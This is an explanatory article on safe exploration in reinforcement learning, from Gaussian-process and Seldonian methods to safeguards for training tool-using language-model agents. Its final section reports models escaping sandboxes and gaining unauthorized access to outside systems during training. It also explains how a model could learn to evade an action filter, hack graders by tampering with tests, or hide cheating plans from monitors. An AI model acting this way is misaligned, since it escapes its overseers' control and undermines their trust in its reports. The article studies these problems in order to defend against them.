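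An engineer can at least estimate a slope, such as how quickly braking distance grows with speed, from the weight of the robot and the grip of its wheels, and she can test the brakes somewhere without an edge. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the noise and slope limits in LoSBO are unknown too, and that estimating a slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. Its own algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm from data, and the paper proves a safety guarantee for this approach.

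Data from the safe region can support such an estimate only if the curve behaves similarly beyond that region. For example, the sliding robot's readings up to 0.75 m/s suggest a slope of about 40, and an engineer who doubled that for safety would still choose about 80, far below 300.

### From settings to sequences of actions

SafeOpt can test any speed it has certified as safe, regardless of what it tested before, but a robot exploring a floor must reach each safe square through other safe squares and be able to leave it again.

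*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to such systems. It uses a Gaussian process to model how the system moves and a *Lyapunov function* to certify safety. A Lyapunov function gives each state a value, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the value falls at every step from every state below some level, even for the least favourable movement that the model allows, the system cannot rise past that level. As the algorithm collects data, the model becomes more accurate and the certified region can grow. In the paper's simulation, an upright pendulum never fell over while the policy was learning. However, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the guarantee relied on resetting the system at every time step.

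SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious backup policy that already meets the safety limit. An engineer can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot took that action and then switched to the backup policy. The estimate includes a penalty for every step where the model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 5, the robot has already incurred a cost of 2, and later costs count in full. An action with an estimated future cost of 2.5 is allowed because the total is 4.5. If the estimate were 3.5, the total would exceed the limit, so the backup policy would take over.

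SOOPER trains its learning policy inside the learned model, where mistakes cause no real harm. Each simulated attempt ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from that point. The learner therefore earns more by avoiding a takeover when it can safely do better. Action filters often fail to provide this incentive to rely less on the cautious policy.

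The proof assumes normally distributed noise, known bounds on the slopes and norms of the system's behaviour, and a cautious policy that is safe. Under these assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. Wendl and colleagues also prove that the average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertainty by drawing many possible models of the system at random. A policy may control the real robot only if its expected cost stays below the limit by some margin in every sampled model. If at least one of these models is close enough to reality, the policy is safe in reality too. If each model has a 1% chance of being close enough, drawing 299 of them gives a 95% chance that at least one is.

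The number of models the proof requires also depends on B, the same hard-to-choose limit on the norm. For a robot whose state consists of four numbers, raising B from 2 to 3 multiplies the required number by about 22,000. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover runs that use fewer than the proof requires. The proof also assumes normally distributed noise and prior knowledge that identifies at least one safe policy. Under these conditions, the algorithm is safe in every episode, with high probability, and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. That policy is nearly optimal only among those the algorithm can reach by safe changes, much as SafeOpt cannot cross a dangerous gap.

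Yang and colleagues aim for the strongest safety limit, in environments without chance. For each state and action, their algorithm keeps a list of the states that might follow. It finds the *feasible zone*, which contains the actions after which the robot can stay safe forever, whichever listed state follows. The robot explores this zone and learns which states actually follow. A limit on how abruptly the environment can change then lets the algorithm rule out some of the possible next states for actions outside the zone, which enlarges the zone. The process ends when the lists and the zone stop changing.

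They also prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside. A method like this must therefore assume some form of continuity. The guarantee holds only if the starting list of possible next states always includes the true one, or at least never understates the danger, and if the assumed slope limit is no lower than the true limit.

The method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) takes less computing than a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as many measurements take a Gaussian process about a thousand times as long. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, instead estimates the danger at each square from a weighted average of nearby measurements, which it can update in constant time. Averaging introduces an error that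 more measurements don't remove. If the robot averaged margins from speeds up to 0.05 m/s away, with a slope limit of 100, the result could be off by 5 cm.

CoLSafe-MDP allows for this error and sends the robot into a square only if the robot can also get back. It requires knowledge of where each move leads, which squares are safe at the start and how fast danger can change. With a chosen probability, the robot then never enters an unsafe square.

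### What happened in the tests of 2026

The four algorithms did well in their developers' own tests, though "no violation" does not mean the same thing in each row.

| Work | Main tests | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | Five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with different physics; a real remote-controlled race car | Average cost stayed within the limit |
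| Vignola and colleagues | Swinging up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart; a real race car | Average cost stayed within the limit |
| Yang and colleagues | Three simulated control tasks, including steering around an obstacle | None |
| Murali and colleagues | A synthetic grid of 20 by 20 squares; a simulated rover on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain | None |

In the simulations by Wendl and colleagues, each cost figure is normally an average over 128 attempts, so a single attempt may have exceeded the limit. In the race-car test by Vignola and colleagues, the cost is the energy the car loses in collisions with tyres, so the car can touch a tyre lightly and still stay within the limit.

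Both teams drove a fast car at 60 control steps per second, with delays in its steering and position measurements, which is a much harder test than a grid. SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its cautious starting policy over five runs. But on the cars, both teams replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, and nobody has proved that such an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are wide enough. Fiedler and colleagues' objection to SafeOpt therefore also applies here. The car tests are good evidence that the algorithms can work, but the proofs do not cover them.

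Vignola and colleagues also tested a version of the algorithm that ignores uncertainty and checks each policy only against the average model. It broke the safety limit in both simulated tasks and scored worse on the safety measure on the real car, because averaging hid the danger, as it did with the jammed gate.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of setting the slope limit too high. In their simplest task, a moving object with a position and a speed, the true value is 1.73. With the limit set to 1.73 or 1.90, the algorithm explored the whole region in which it is possible to stay safe. With 2.00, only 16% above the true value, it stopped after exploring 1.08% of that region.

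The workshop robot could get stuck just as suddenly if its motor offered only speeds 0.1 m/s apart. After the first reading, the margin could be as low as 25 cm. With a slope limit of 250, the robot can then try 0.6 m/s. With a limit of 300, the algorithm can certify speeds only up to 0.58 m/s, so the robot stays at 0.5 m/s for good. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high limit and lowering it until the algorithm makes progress, but never below the true value. An experimenter who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

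The correct slope does not always give full coverage either. With it, the algorithm explored about 52% of the region in the pendulum task and about 96% in the obstacle task. Coverage also depends on what the algorithm knows at the start. In the simplest task, Yang and colleagues had given it exact knowledge of a small area around the resting point. Without that knowledge, it explored 0.04% of the region.

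On the Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time. An older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe square. Murali and colleagues had set the width of that method's uncertainty bounds by hand, so the violation does not contradict its proof. They had also reused the slope limit for their own algorithm from the synthetic grid. Their algorithm computes faster but needs more measurements, which is a poor tradeoff if a real robot has to drive somewhere for each one.

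### Finding a safe dose

Medicine was among the first intended uses of SafeOpt, and Sui and colleagues evaluated it on therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. Cancer researchers were already using statistical models to approach a safety limit from below. In the first trials of a new cancer drug, a higher dose may work better but is more likely to cause severe side effects. Doctors look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, at which the risk of severe side effects reaches a level they chose beforehand, such as one patient in three.

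Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer Phase I Clinical Trials*, proposed a rule called escalation with overdose control. The trial starts at a low dose that the doctors consider safe. After each result, a statistical model updates the probability that each dose is above the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient receives the highest dose for which this probability is at most a fixed bound, such as 25%.

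Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that 200 mg is too much, 22% for 250 mg and 40% for 300 mg. The next patient receives 250 mg. If she has a severe side effect and the probabilities rise to 19%, 36% and 55%, the patient after her receives 200 mg.

A 25% risk of crossing the limit would be unacceptable for a robot working above people's heads. It is easier to accept in a cancer trial, because too low a dose may leave a serious illness without effective treatment, and a dose above the limit does not injure every patient who receives it. Like SafeOpt, the rule depends on an assumption about the curve, in this case that risk rises with the dose in a particular way. If the real risk jumps at some dose, the recommended dose can be too high.

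The rule only recommends a dose. A qualified physician remains responsible for the medical decisions in a trial and can give less, delay the next patient or stop treatment. A lower dose keeps the probability of an overdose within the bound, which a dose above the rule's limit would exceed. Days or weeks often pass between dose decisions, so the doctors have time to review each one, unlike an operator beside a fast robot.

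## Testing a new policy before adopting it

Some learning algorithms use the time between decisions, as the doctors in a cancer trial do. While the old policy stays in control, the algorithm uses records of that policy's work to search for a better policy. It then calculates whether the new policy would meet the safety limit, and replaces the old one only if the evidence is strong enough.

### A test that can refuse

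Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it limits the probability of returning an unacceptable policy. Their basic design has five steps:

1. The user defines g, the measure of undesirable behaviour, and chooses δ, the accepted probability of getting an unacceptable policy.
2. The algorithm divides the records into two parts.
3. It uses one part to pick a single candidate policy.
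4. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, with confidence 1 − δ.
5. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

Suppose a trip by the workshop robot counts as unsafe if the robot comes within 10 cm of the open edge, and the user accepts at most 10% unsafe trips. Then g is the candidate's true share of unsafe trips minus 0.10. She sets δ to 0.05, so the test has at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that is unsafe on more than 10% of trips.

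The true share is unknown, so the algorithm needs a bound that allows for luck. *Hoeffding's inequality* provides one for the average of m independent results that all lie within a range of width b:

upper bound = average + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

If an unsafe trip scores 1 and any other trip scores 0, b is 1. We assume for now that the recorded trips show how the candidate would drive.

| Test trips | Unsafe trips | Allowance for luck | Upper bound on the unsafe share | Decision at a limit of 0.10 |
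|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 (2%) | 0.087 | 0.107 | Keep the old policy |
| 400 | 8 (2%) | 0.061 | 0.081 | Adopt the candidate |

The candidate looks equally safe in both rows. The algorithm rejects it after 200 trips only because 200 trips provide too little evidence, so a rejection does not mean the candidate is dangerous.

The test needs records that were not used to choose the candidate, because a candidate that looked good by luck on one set of records has no such advantage on another. One of Thomas and colleagues' algorithms uses 20% of the data to choose the candidate and 80% to test it, so a test on 400 trips would require records of 500.

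While choosing a policy to test, the algorithm predicts whether each candidate would pass. Suppose a fast policy has 4% unsafe trips in the first part of the data and a slower one has 2%. With 400 test trips, the predicted bounds are 0.101 and 0.081, so the algorithm selects the slower policy for the test. Thomas and colleagues make these predictions deliberately pessimistic, because with optimistic ones, too many of the candidates sent to the test would fail it.

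### The price of a bound that always holds

Hoeffding's inequality works for any pattern of results within the range, but because it is so general, it requires many tests. To show that at most 1% of trips are unsafe, the robot would need 14,979 test trips with no unsafe ones. When every result is either safe or unsafe, an exact calculation requires only 299. But many harms vary in degree, such as the force of a collision, and the exact calculation does not apply to them.

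Thomas and colleagues therefore also build *quasi-Seldonian* algorithms, which use approximate bounds such as those from Student's t-test. This test assumes that the average of many results follows a normal distribution. With 4 unsafe trips in 200, it gives an upper bound of about 0.036 instead of 0.107, and the candidate passes easily. In the résumé example, the algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. The version based on the t-test needed about 10,000 and still kept its error rate below 5%.

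The approximation can fail badly for rare accidents. If the robot makes 20 test trips and none is unsafe, the results do not vary, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the rate of unsafe trips. A policy that makes the robot fall on average once in 50 trips has about a 67% chance of completing 20 trips without a fall. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know which false assumptions a quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on, and ask researchers to state them clearly.

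Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. On average, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.27 grade points between the average errors. The team's quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept this gap to 0.03 or less.

### Judging a new policy from old trips

The 400 trips in the example can't show directly how the candidate drives, because the robot made them under the old policy. Letting the candidate drive in order to collect better records would mean running an untested policy. *Importance sampling* avoids this by giving each old trip a weight:

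weight = probability of the trip under the candidate / probability under the old policy.

Suppose the old policy takes a route along the edge on 10% of trips and an inner route on 90%, while the candidate takes each route half the time. An edge trip then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an inner trip 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

| Route | Recorded trips | Unsafe trips | Weight | Unsafe trips after weighting |
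|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 40 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Inner | 360 | 4 | 0.56 | 2.2 |

The weighted total is 22.2 in 400 trips, so the candidate's estimated share of unsafe trips is 5.6%. The unweighted share of 2% would have understated the danger by almost two-thirds.

The weights also widen the bound. A single unsafe trip can now count as 5, so b is 5 and the allowance for luck grows from 0.061 to 0.306. This raises the upper bound to 0.36, far above the limit. With the same estimate of 5.6%, the candidate would need about 19,000 test trips to pass, compared with about 760 if the robot had made the trips under the candidate itself. The estimate is less certain because it depends mainly on the 40 edge trips, where one more unsafe trip would raise it by 1.25 percentage points.

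The problem gets worse when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because their weights multiply. If the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the old policy to make each of 20 moves on a trip, the trip has a weight of about 3,300. A few such trips can dominate the estimate.

Reweighting fails for actions the old policy never takes, because there are no records to reweight. If the robot has always used the right-hand ramp, its records contain nothing about the left-hand one. Thomas and colleagues note that some variation in the old policy is essential for any improvement. All the exploration therefore comes from the old policy, and somebody has to judge that its variations are safe enough before the algorithm has tested anything. The method also needs the probability of each action, which nobody knows if a person drove the robot by hand.

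### Simulated insulin treatment

Thomas and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. People with this disease inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too far. Too much insulin makes it fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. In the experiment, the dose came from the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

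A doctor has to adjust two settings, CF and CR, for each patient. If the patient's blood sugar is 168, the target is 108 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrates, then a CF of 12 and a CR of 10 give an insulin dose of (168 − 108)/12 + 60/10 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 12.1 units and increases the risk of low blood sugar.

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal trials. The simulated patient ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. The researchers assumed that a doctor had specified a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the treatment used a random pair of settings from these ranges each day. Using the records, the algorithm could switch to one of 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

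The undesirable behaviour was an increase in low blood sugar, which the researchers measured by how far and for how long the patient's level was below the target. They set δ to 0.05. A comparison algorithm used the same records and 27 options but had no safety test, and chose the option with the highest estimated reward. That reward already penalized a level below the target twice as heavily as a level equally far above it.

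The researchers ran both algorithms 200 times, with between 5 days and a year of data.

| | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm | Comparison algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Made low blood sugar more frequent | Never, in any trial | Often with little data; in at most about 5% of trials once it had roughly 75 days |
| Changed the treatment | In some trials after one month, frequently from about 75 days, always after five months | Always |

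The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to change the treatment frequently at about the point where the comparison algorithm became reasonably safe, so the safety test caused little delay. The comparison algorithm could not detect that point and changed the treatment from the start. Its failures show that a heavy penalty does not prevent harm when the algorithm has too little data to estimate the penalty correctly.

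Seeing no harmful change in 200 trials is strong evidence that the error rate was below 5%, since even a true rate of 1.5% would produce that result only about one time in 20. Thomas and colleagues also tested all ten simulated adults in the software under several definitions of harm, running 32 trials for each patient under each definition. The rate of undesirable behaviour stayed well below 5% in every case.

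Several choices made the task easier. With only 27 options, the algorithm could test each one on all of its records instead of splitting them. It computed 28 bounds, one for each option and one for the old treatment, and allowed each an error probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.002. A neural network with millions of possible settings would need a different method. The researchers also used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise in the weighted estimates. Without that model, the algorithm made harmful changes more often, though still in well under 5% of trials.

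The guarantee covered the change of treatment but not the days when the data were collected. The doctor's original range included settings that often caused low blood sugar, and the simulated patient had to spend days on those settings before the algorithm could learn to avoid them. This is acceptable if the patient would have received that treatment anyway, but it would be harder to justify if somebody widened the range just to give the algorithm more to learn from. Thomas and colleagues intended the experiment as an illustration and do not recommend the algorithm for clinical use as it stands.

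### Holding back a policy that someone else trained

A Seldonian algorithm either returns a policy or returns none. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for a user who has a safe old policy and an ambitious new one. Its method lets the new policy act but limits how far it can depart from the old one. The method works only on the actions the new policy proposes, so it can be used no matter who trained that policy or how.

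The limit is a cap, β, on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. For action a in situation x, the controlled policy's probability is proportional to

min(new policy's probability of a, β × old policy's probability of a).

Suppose the old policy again takes the edge route on 10% of trips, and a new policy trained for speed would take it on 80%. With β at 2, the edge route gets min(0.8, 2 × 0.1) = 0.2, and the inner route gets min(0.2, 2 × 0.9) = 0.2. These weights are equal, so the robot takes each route half the time.

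The method does this by *rejection sampling*, without retraining the new policy. It draws proposals from the new policy and discards some of them before the robot moves. Out of 100 proposals, about 80 are for the edge route and 20 for the inner one. The method accepts every inner proposal and one edge proposal in four, which leaves 20 of each. This takes extra computing time, because the method discards 60 proposals to get 40 trips.

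To choose β, the method starts from a value so low that the robot behaves as it did under the old policy, then raises it in steps. At each step it reweights the old records to estimate the share of unsafe trips. To be cautious, it also adds one imaginary unsafe trip with the largest possible weight. It stops when the estimate exceeds the user's limit, α, and goes back to the previous value. With the same 400 records as before, the steps could look like this:

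| Cap β | Trips by the edge route | Estimated share of unsafe trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 10.0% |

If α is 7%, the method chooses a cap of 2. It stops at the first failure because the risk estimates are noisy. If it checked every cap and picked the highest one that looked safe, it would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance.

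### A promise about the average

With a cap of 2, the robot takes each route half the time, as the candidate in the importance sampling example did. Hoeffding's inequality gave that candidate an upper bound of 0.36, yet the new method accepts the same behaviour at a limit of 0.07, using the same records. It can do so because Prinster and colleagues limit the expected harm, averaged over the records the algorithm might have received and the situations the robot might meet, whereas a Seldonian algorithm controls the probability of returning a policy that exceeds the limit.

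An average can meet a safety limit even when some policies far exceed it. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the records lead to a policy with 2% unsafe trips, and in the tenth they lead to one with 50%. The average is 6.8%, which meets a limit of 7%. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ at 0.05 could not behave this way, because it can return a policy that exceeds the limit in at most 5% of cases, and here that happens in 10%.

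The Seldonian guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining 5% of policies are. If 95% of policies had exactly 7% unsafe trips and the other 5% were unsafe on every trip, the average would be almost 12%. Prinster and colleagues point out that neither kind of guarantee is always stronger than the other. The average is what matters for frequent, minor harms such as scuffed crates, but a user whose robot works above people's heads has more reason to want high confidence in the particular policy she is about to adopt.

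The average can also exceed α slightly. The theorem states that

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the greatest possible harm on one occasion and ε measures how much the chosen cap would typically change if one record were different. With α at 0.07, B at 1 and a typical change of 1%, the bound is about 0.079. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute after several rounds of learning. The working program approximates them, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

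### How the cap performed

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on computer problems in which a violation wastes an attempt but injures nobody. In one set of tests, an algorithm chose which data to learn from next to predict robot-arm movements, airfoil measurements or healthcare use. The researchers had marked some of the data as off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the predictions improved, and in some cases they became more accurate than without any control.

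A harder test imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, many of which were invalid because they broke the test's rules. Without control, the share of invalid strings soon rose above 80%. The method kept it within the chosen limit while the strings continued to improve. Limits above 60% led to slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

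The third problem was to find the highest point of a mathematical function without entering forbidden regions. A standard method exceeded the 40% limit on violations at all three settings tested. With the cap, violations stayed well below the limit, and the results were about as good or better.

These tests show that the cap can keep violations near a number the user chooses, without the trial and error that a penalty requires. They are weaker evidence that it can prevent accidents. A limit of 20% or 60% violations is useful when a violation means one failed attempt, but a user who wants to prevent falls would need a limit far below 1%. Prinster and colleagues also did not test the method on a physical robot.

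### When the old policy is a poor starting point

Both methods rely on the old policy when the evidence for a change is weak. A Seldonian algorithm keeps using that policy, and the cap makes the robot behave more like it, so the robot will still be dangerous if the old policy is.

The insulin algorithm compares the new treatment only with the old one. If the old treatment causes dangerous lows every week, the algorithm can accept a new treatment that causes them just as often. A user can avoid this by stating g as an absolute limit, like the 10% for the workshop robot, but the algorithm may then reject every candidate and leave her with the old policy, even if it breaks the limit.

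Prinster and colleagues assume that the old policy's true risk is at most α. They argue that this assumption is weak, because a user who knows little can set α high enough for some existing policy to meet it. Raising α lets the proof apply, but it does not make the robot any safer. If the best available policy falls on 30% of trips, α must be at least 30%, a limit the workshop probably cannot accept.

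### When conditions change after the test

A test on last month's trips is informative about next month's only if conditions stay similar. Suppose 2% of a robot's trips under a policy are unsafe on a dry floor and 15% on a wet one. The policy passes the test in summer, but in winter the floor is wet on three days out of four. The share of unsafe trips rises to almost 12%, above the limit of 10%, although neither the policy nor the calculation contains an error.

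Prinster and colleagues advise users to recalibrate when the mix of situations shifts, or to accept that the risk may exceed the limit. They point to statistical monitoring that can detect shifts, and to later Seldonian algorithms that forecast changes over time or allow for a different population after training. Monitoring detects a change only after some evidence has built up, so the robot may already have made several trips on the wet floor.

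Even in stable conditions, a policy can be safe on average but dangerous in one situation. If the floor is wet on only one day in 20, 2.65% of all trips are unsafe and the policy passes, but anyone working near the robot on wet days still faces a 15% risk. The user could set a separate limit for wet days, but the algorithm would then need enough wet-day trips to test it.

### When the user tests again and again

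A δ of 0.05 applies to one use of the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm rejects a candidate and the user keeps trying others until one passes. If 20 candidates are unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

She can restore the guarantee by dividing δ among the tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025. In the workshop example with 400 trips and 2% unsafe, this raises the upper bound from 0.081 to 0.107, so the algorithm rejects the candidate it would otherwise have adopted. She needs 800 trips to bring the bound back to 0.081, so 20 tests require only twice the data. She has to choose the number of tests before she starts.

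A system that keeps learning has no fixed number of tests. If it adopts a new policy every month with δ at 0.05, the probability of adopting at least one unacceptable policy within a year could be as high as 46%, even if the errors are independent. The designer can instead use 0.025 for the first test and halve δ for each later one, so the total never exceeds 0.05, however long the system runs. The twelfth test then needs about 3.8 times as many trips as a single test at 0.05, and later tests need more still. Eventually the robot may not make enough trips between updates to justify any change.

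Prinster and colleagues designed their method for repeated rounds, and its weights account for the policies that produced the earlier records. The method limits the average harm in each round, so the permitted harm still adds up across rounds. With a limit of 7%, a robot that makes 1,000 trips may have about 70 unsafe ones.

### When nobody named the harm

No amount of data protects against a harm that g does not measure. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that nobody can guarantee that a learning algorithm will never cause undesirable behaviour.

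In the insulin experiment, for example, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more frequent, but it often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which can do lasting damage and which it had not been set up to avoid. When Thomas and colleagues reran the experiment with high blood sugar as the harm to avoid, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. Each of the 27 options either increased the time with high blood sugar or reduced the overall reward, so the old treatment stayed in place.

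## Training language-model agents that use tools

The insulin algorithm could change only two settings, so a doctor could list most of the ways it might do harm. A language model that runs programs on a computer can do harm in far more ways, and companies now train such models by trial and error. In 2026, the safety of that training still depends mostly on people and infrastructure.

### How a training step can touch real systems

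A *language model* is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it is only learning to answer questions, a bad answer during training harms nobody. An *agent* built on a language model also writes commands, which other software carries out, for example by running a program or fetching a file. The software returns the result as text, which the model reads before it writes the next command. At the end, a *grader*, which can be a program or another model, scores the attempt. The learning algorithm then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

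These commands run on real computers during training as well as afterwards. Experimenters therefore put the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that should contain the effects of every command. If the sandbox has a gap, an exploratory action can reach someone else's system.

As with the platform robot's first batch of trips, a penalty comes too late to prevent the first forbidden actions. Suppose each update of the model uses 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt has a 1% chance of including a forbidden action. About 16 attempts will then include one before the algorithm learns from any of them.

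In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warned that an agent might sabotage research or copy itself out of a company's computers while the company was still training it. METR pointed out that tests before release do not catch misbehaviour during training.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. In September, an OpenAI model gained limited internet access during a training run. The other incidents happened in tests, but training and testing both depend on sandboxes to contain what the model does.

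### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point. The company cited the July incident and early evidence that its new model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already called for safeguards at that level beyond those required before release.

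Most of the new measures are outside the learning algorithm. Programs written by a model now run in stronger sandboxes, and OpenAI designed the network so that a break-in at one point does not by itself give access to the internet. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to other AI systems, which examine the agent's commands, its written reasoning and the whole attempt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, so a run that needs 1,000 processors to produce the agent's actions would need about 200 more to monitor them.

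The August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the September incident, the system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds can still issue 108 commands in 18 minutes.

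OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitoring. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have given staff time to stop the attack, but an alert after 30 minutes would be too late to stop a single command that destroys somebody's data. The replay was an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack the monitoring had to catch.

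*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes such arguments harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power.

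The proposal also assigns responsibility to named people. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of training would also answer for safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

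OpenAI has since built a central stop system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. After a decision to stop a model, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it works again.

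| Measure | Who or what carries it out | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Managers and researchers | Before the run continues |
| Sandbox and network limits | Infrastructure | When the agent acts |
| Monitoring and alerts | Other AI models, then staff | Minutes after the action |
| Stopping the run | Staff or Control Room | Up to 35 seconds after the decision |
| Penalties for unsafe behaviour | The grader and the learning algorithm | From the next update of the model |

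By November 2026, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because the model's alignment is less certain then. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

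The September incident led to another pause. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

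### Anthropic's pause and its action filter

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An environment here means a task together with its tools, sandbox and grader. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review or a newer version of the monitoring.

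During evaluations, the monitoring includes an action filter, a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training but modified it so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

A simple penalty for every blocked command could create that incentive. Suppose honest work on a task scores 0.6 on average, while a forbidden shortcut scores 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if the classifier catches it. If the classifier catches the shortcut 90% of the time, the shortcut averages 0.1, and the model learns to work honestly. But if the classifier catches a variant only 20% of the time, the variant averages 0.8, and training favours it. The same thing happened in Road Runner, where the learning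 algorithm found a position the Blocker did not recognise.

The designer could instead discard every attempt in which the filter intervened. The model would then gain nothing by evading the filter in those attempts, but it would also not learn to stop proposing dangerous commands.

### What the learning algorithm contributes

Some of the 2026 safeguards are part of the learning process. OpenAI is improving its *reward models*, the learned graders that score attempts, so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. It also trains models to be more honest about their actions and not to exploit weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight. The company now applies these techniques at more stages of training its most capable models.

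In *reward hacking*, a model exploits its grader to get a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests its program has to pass. The September guidelines call for companies to remove such opportunities from the training tasks and to penalize the attempts that remain, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend that automated graders never see the model's written reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down, which would make monitoring harder.

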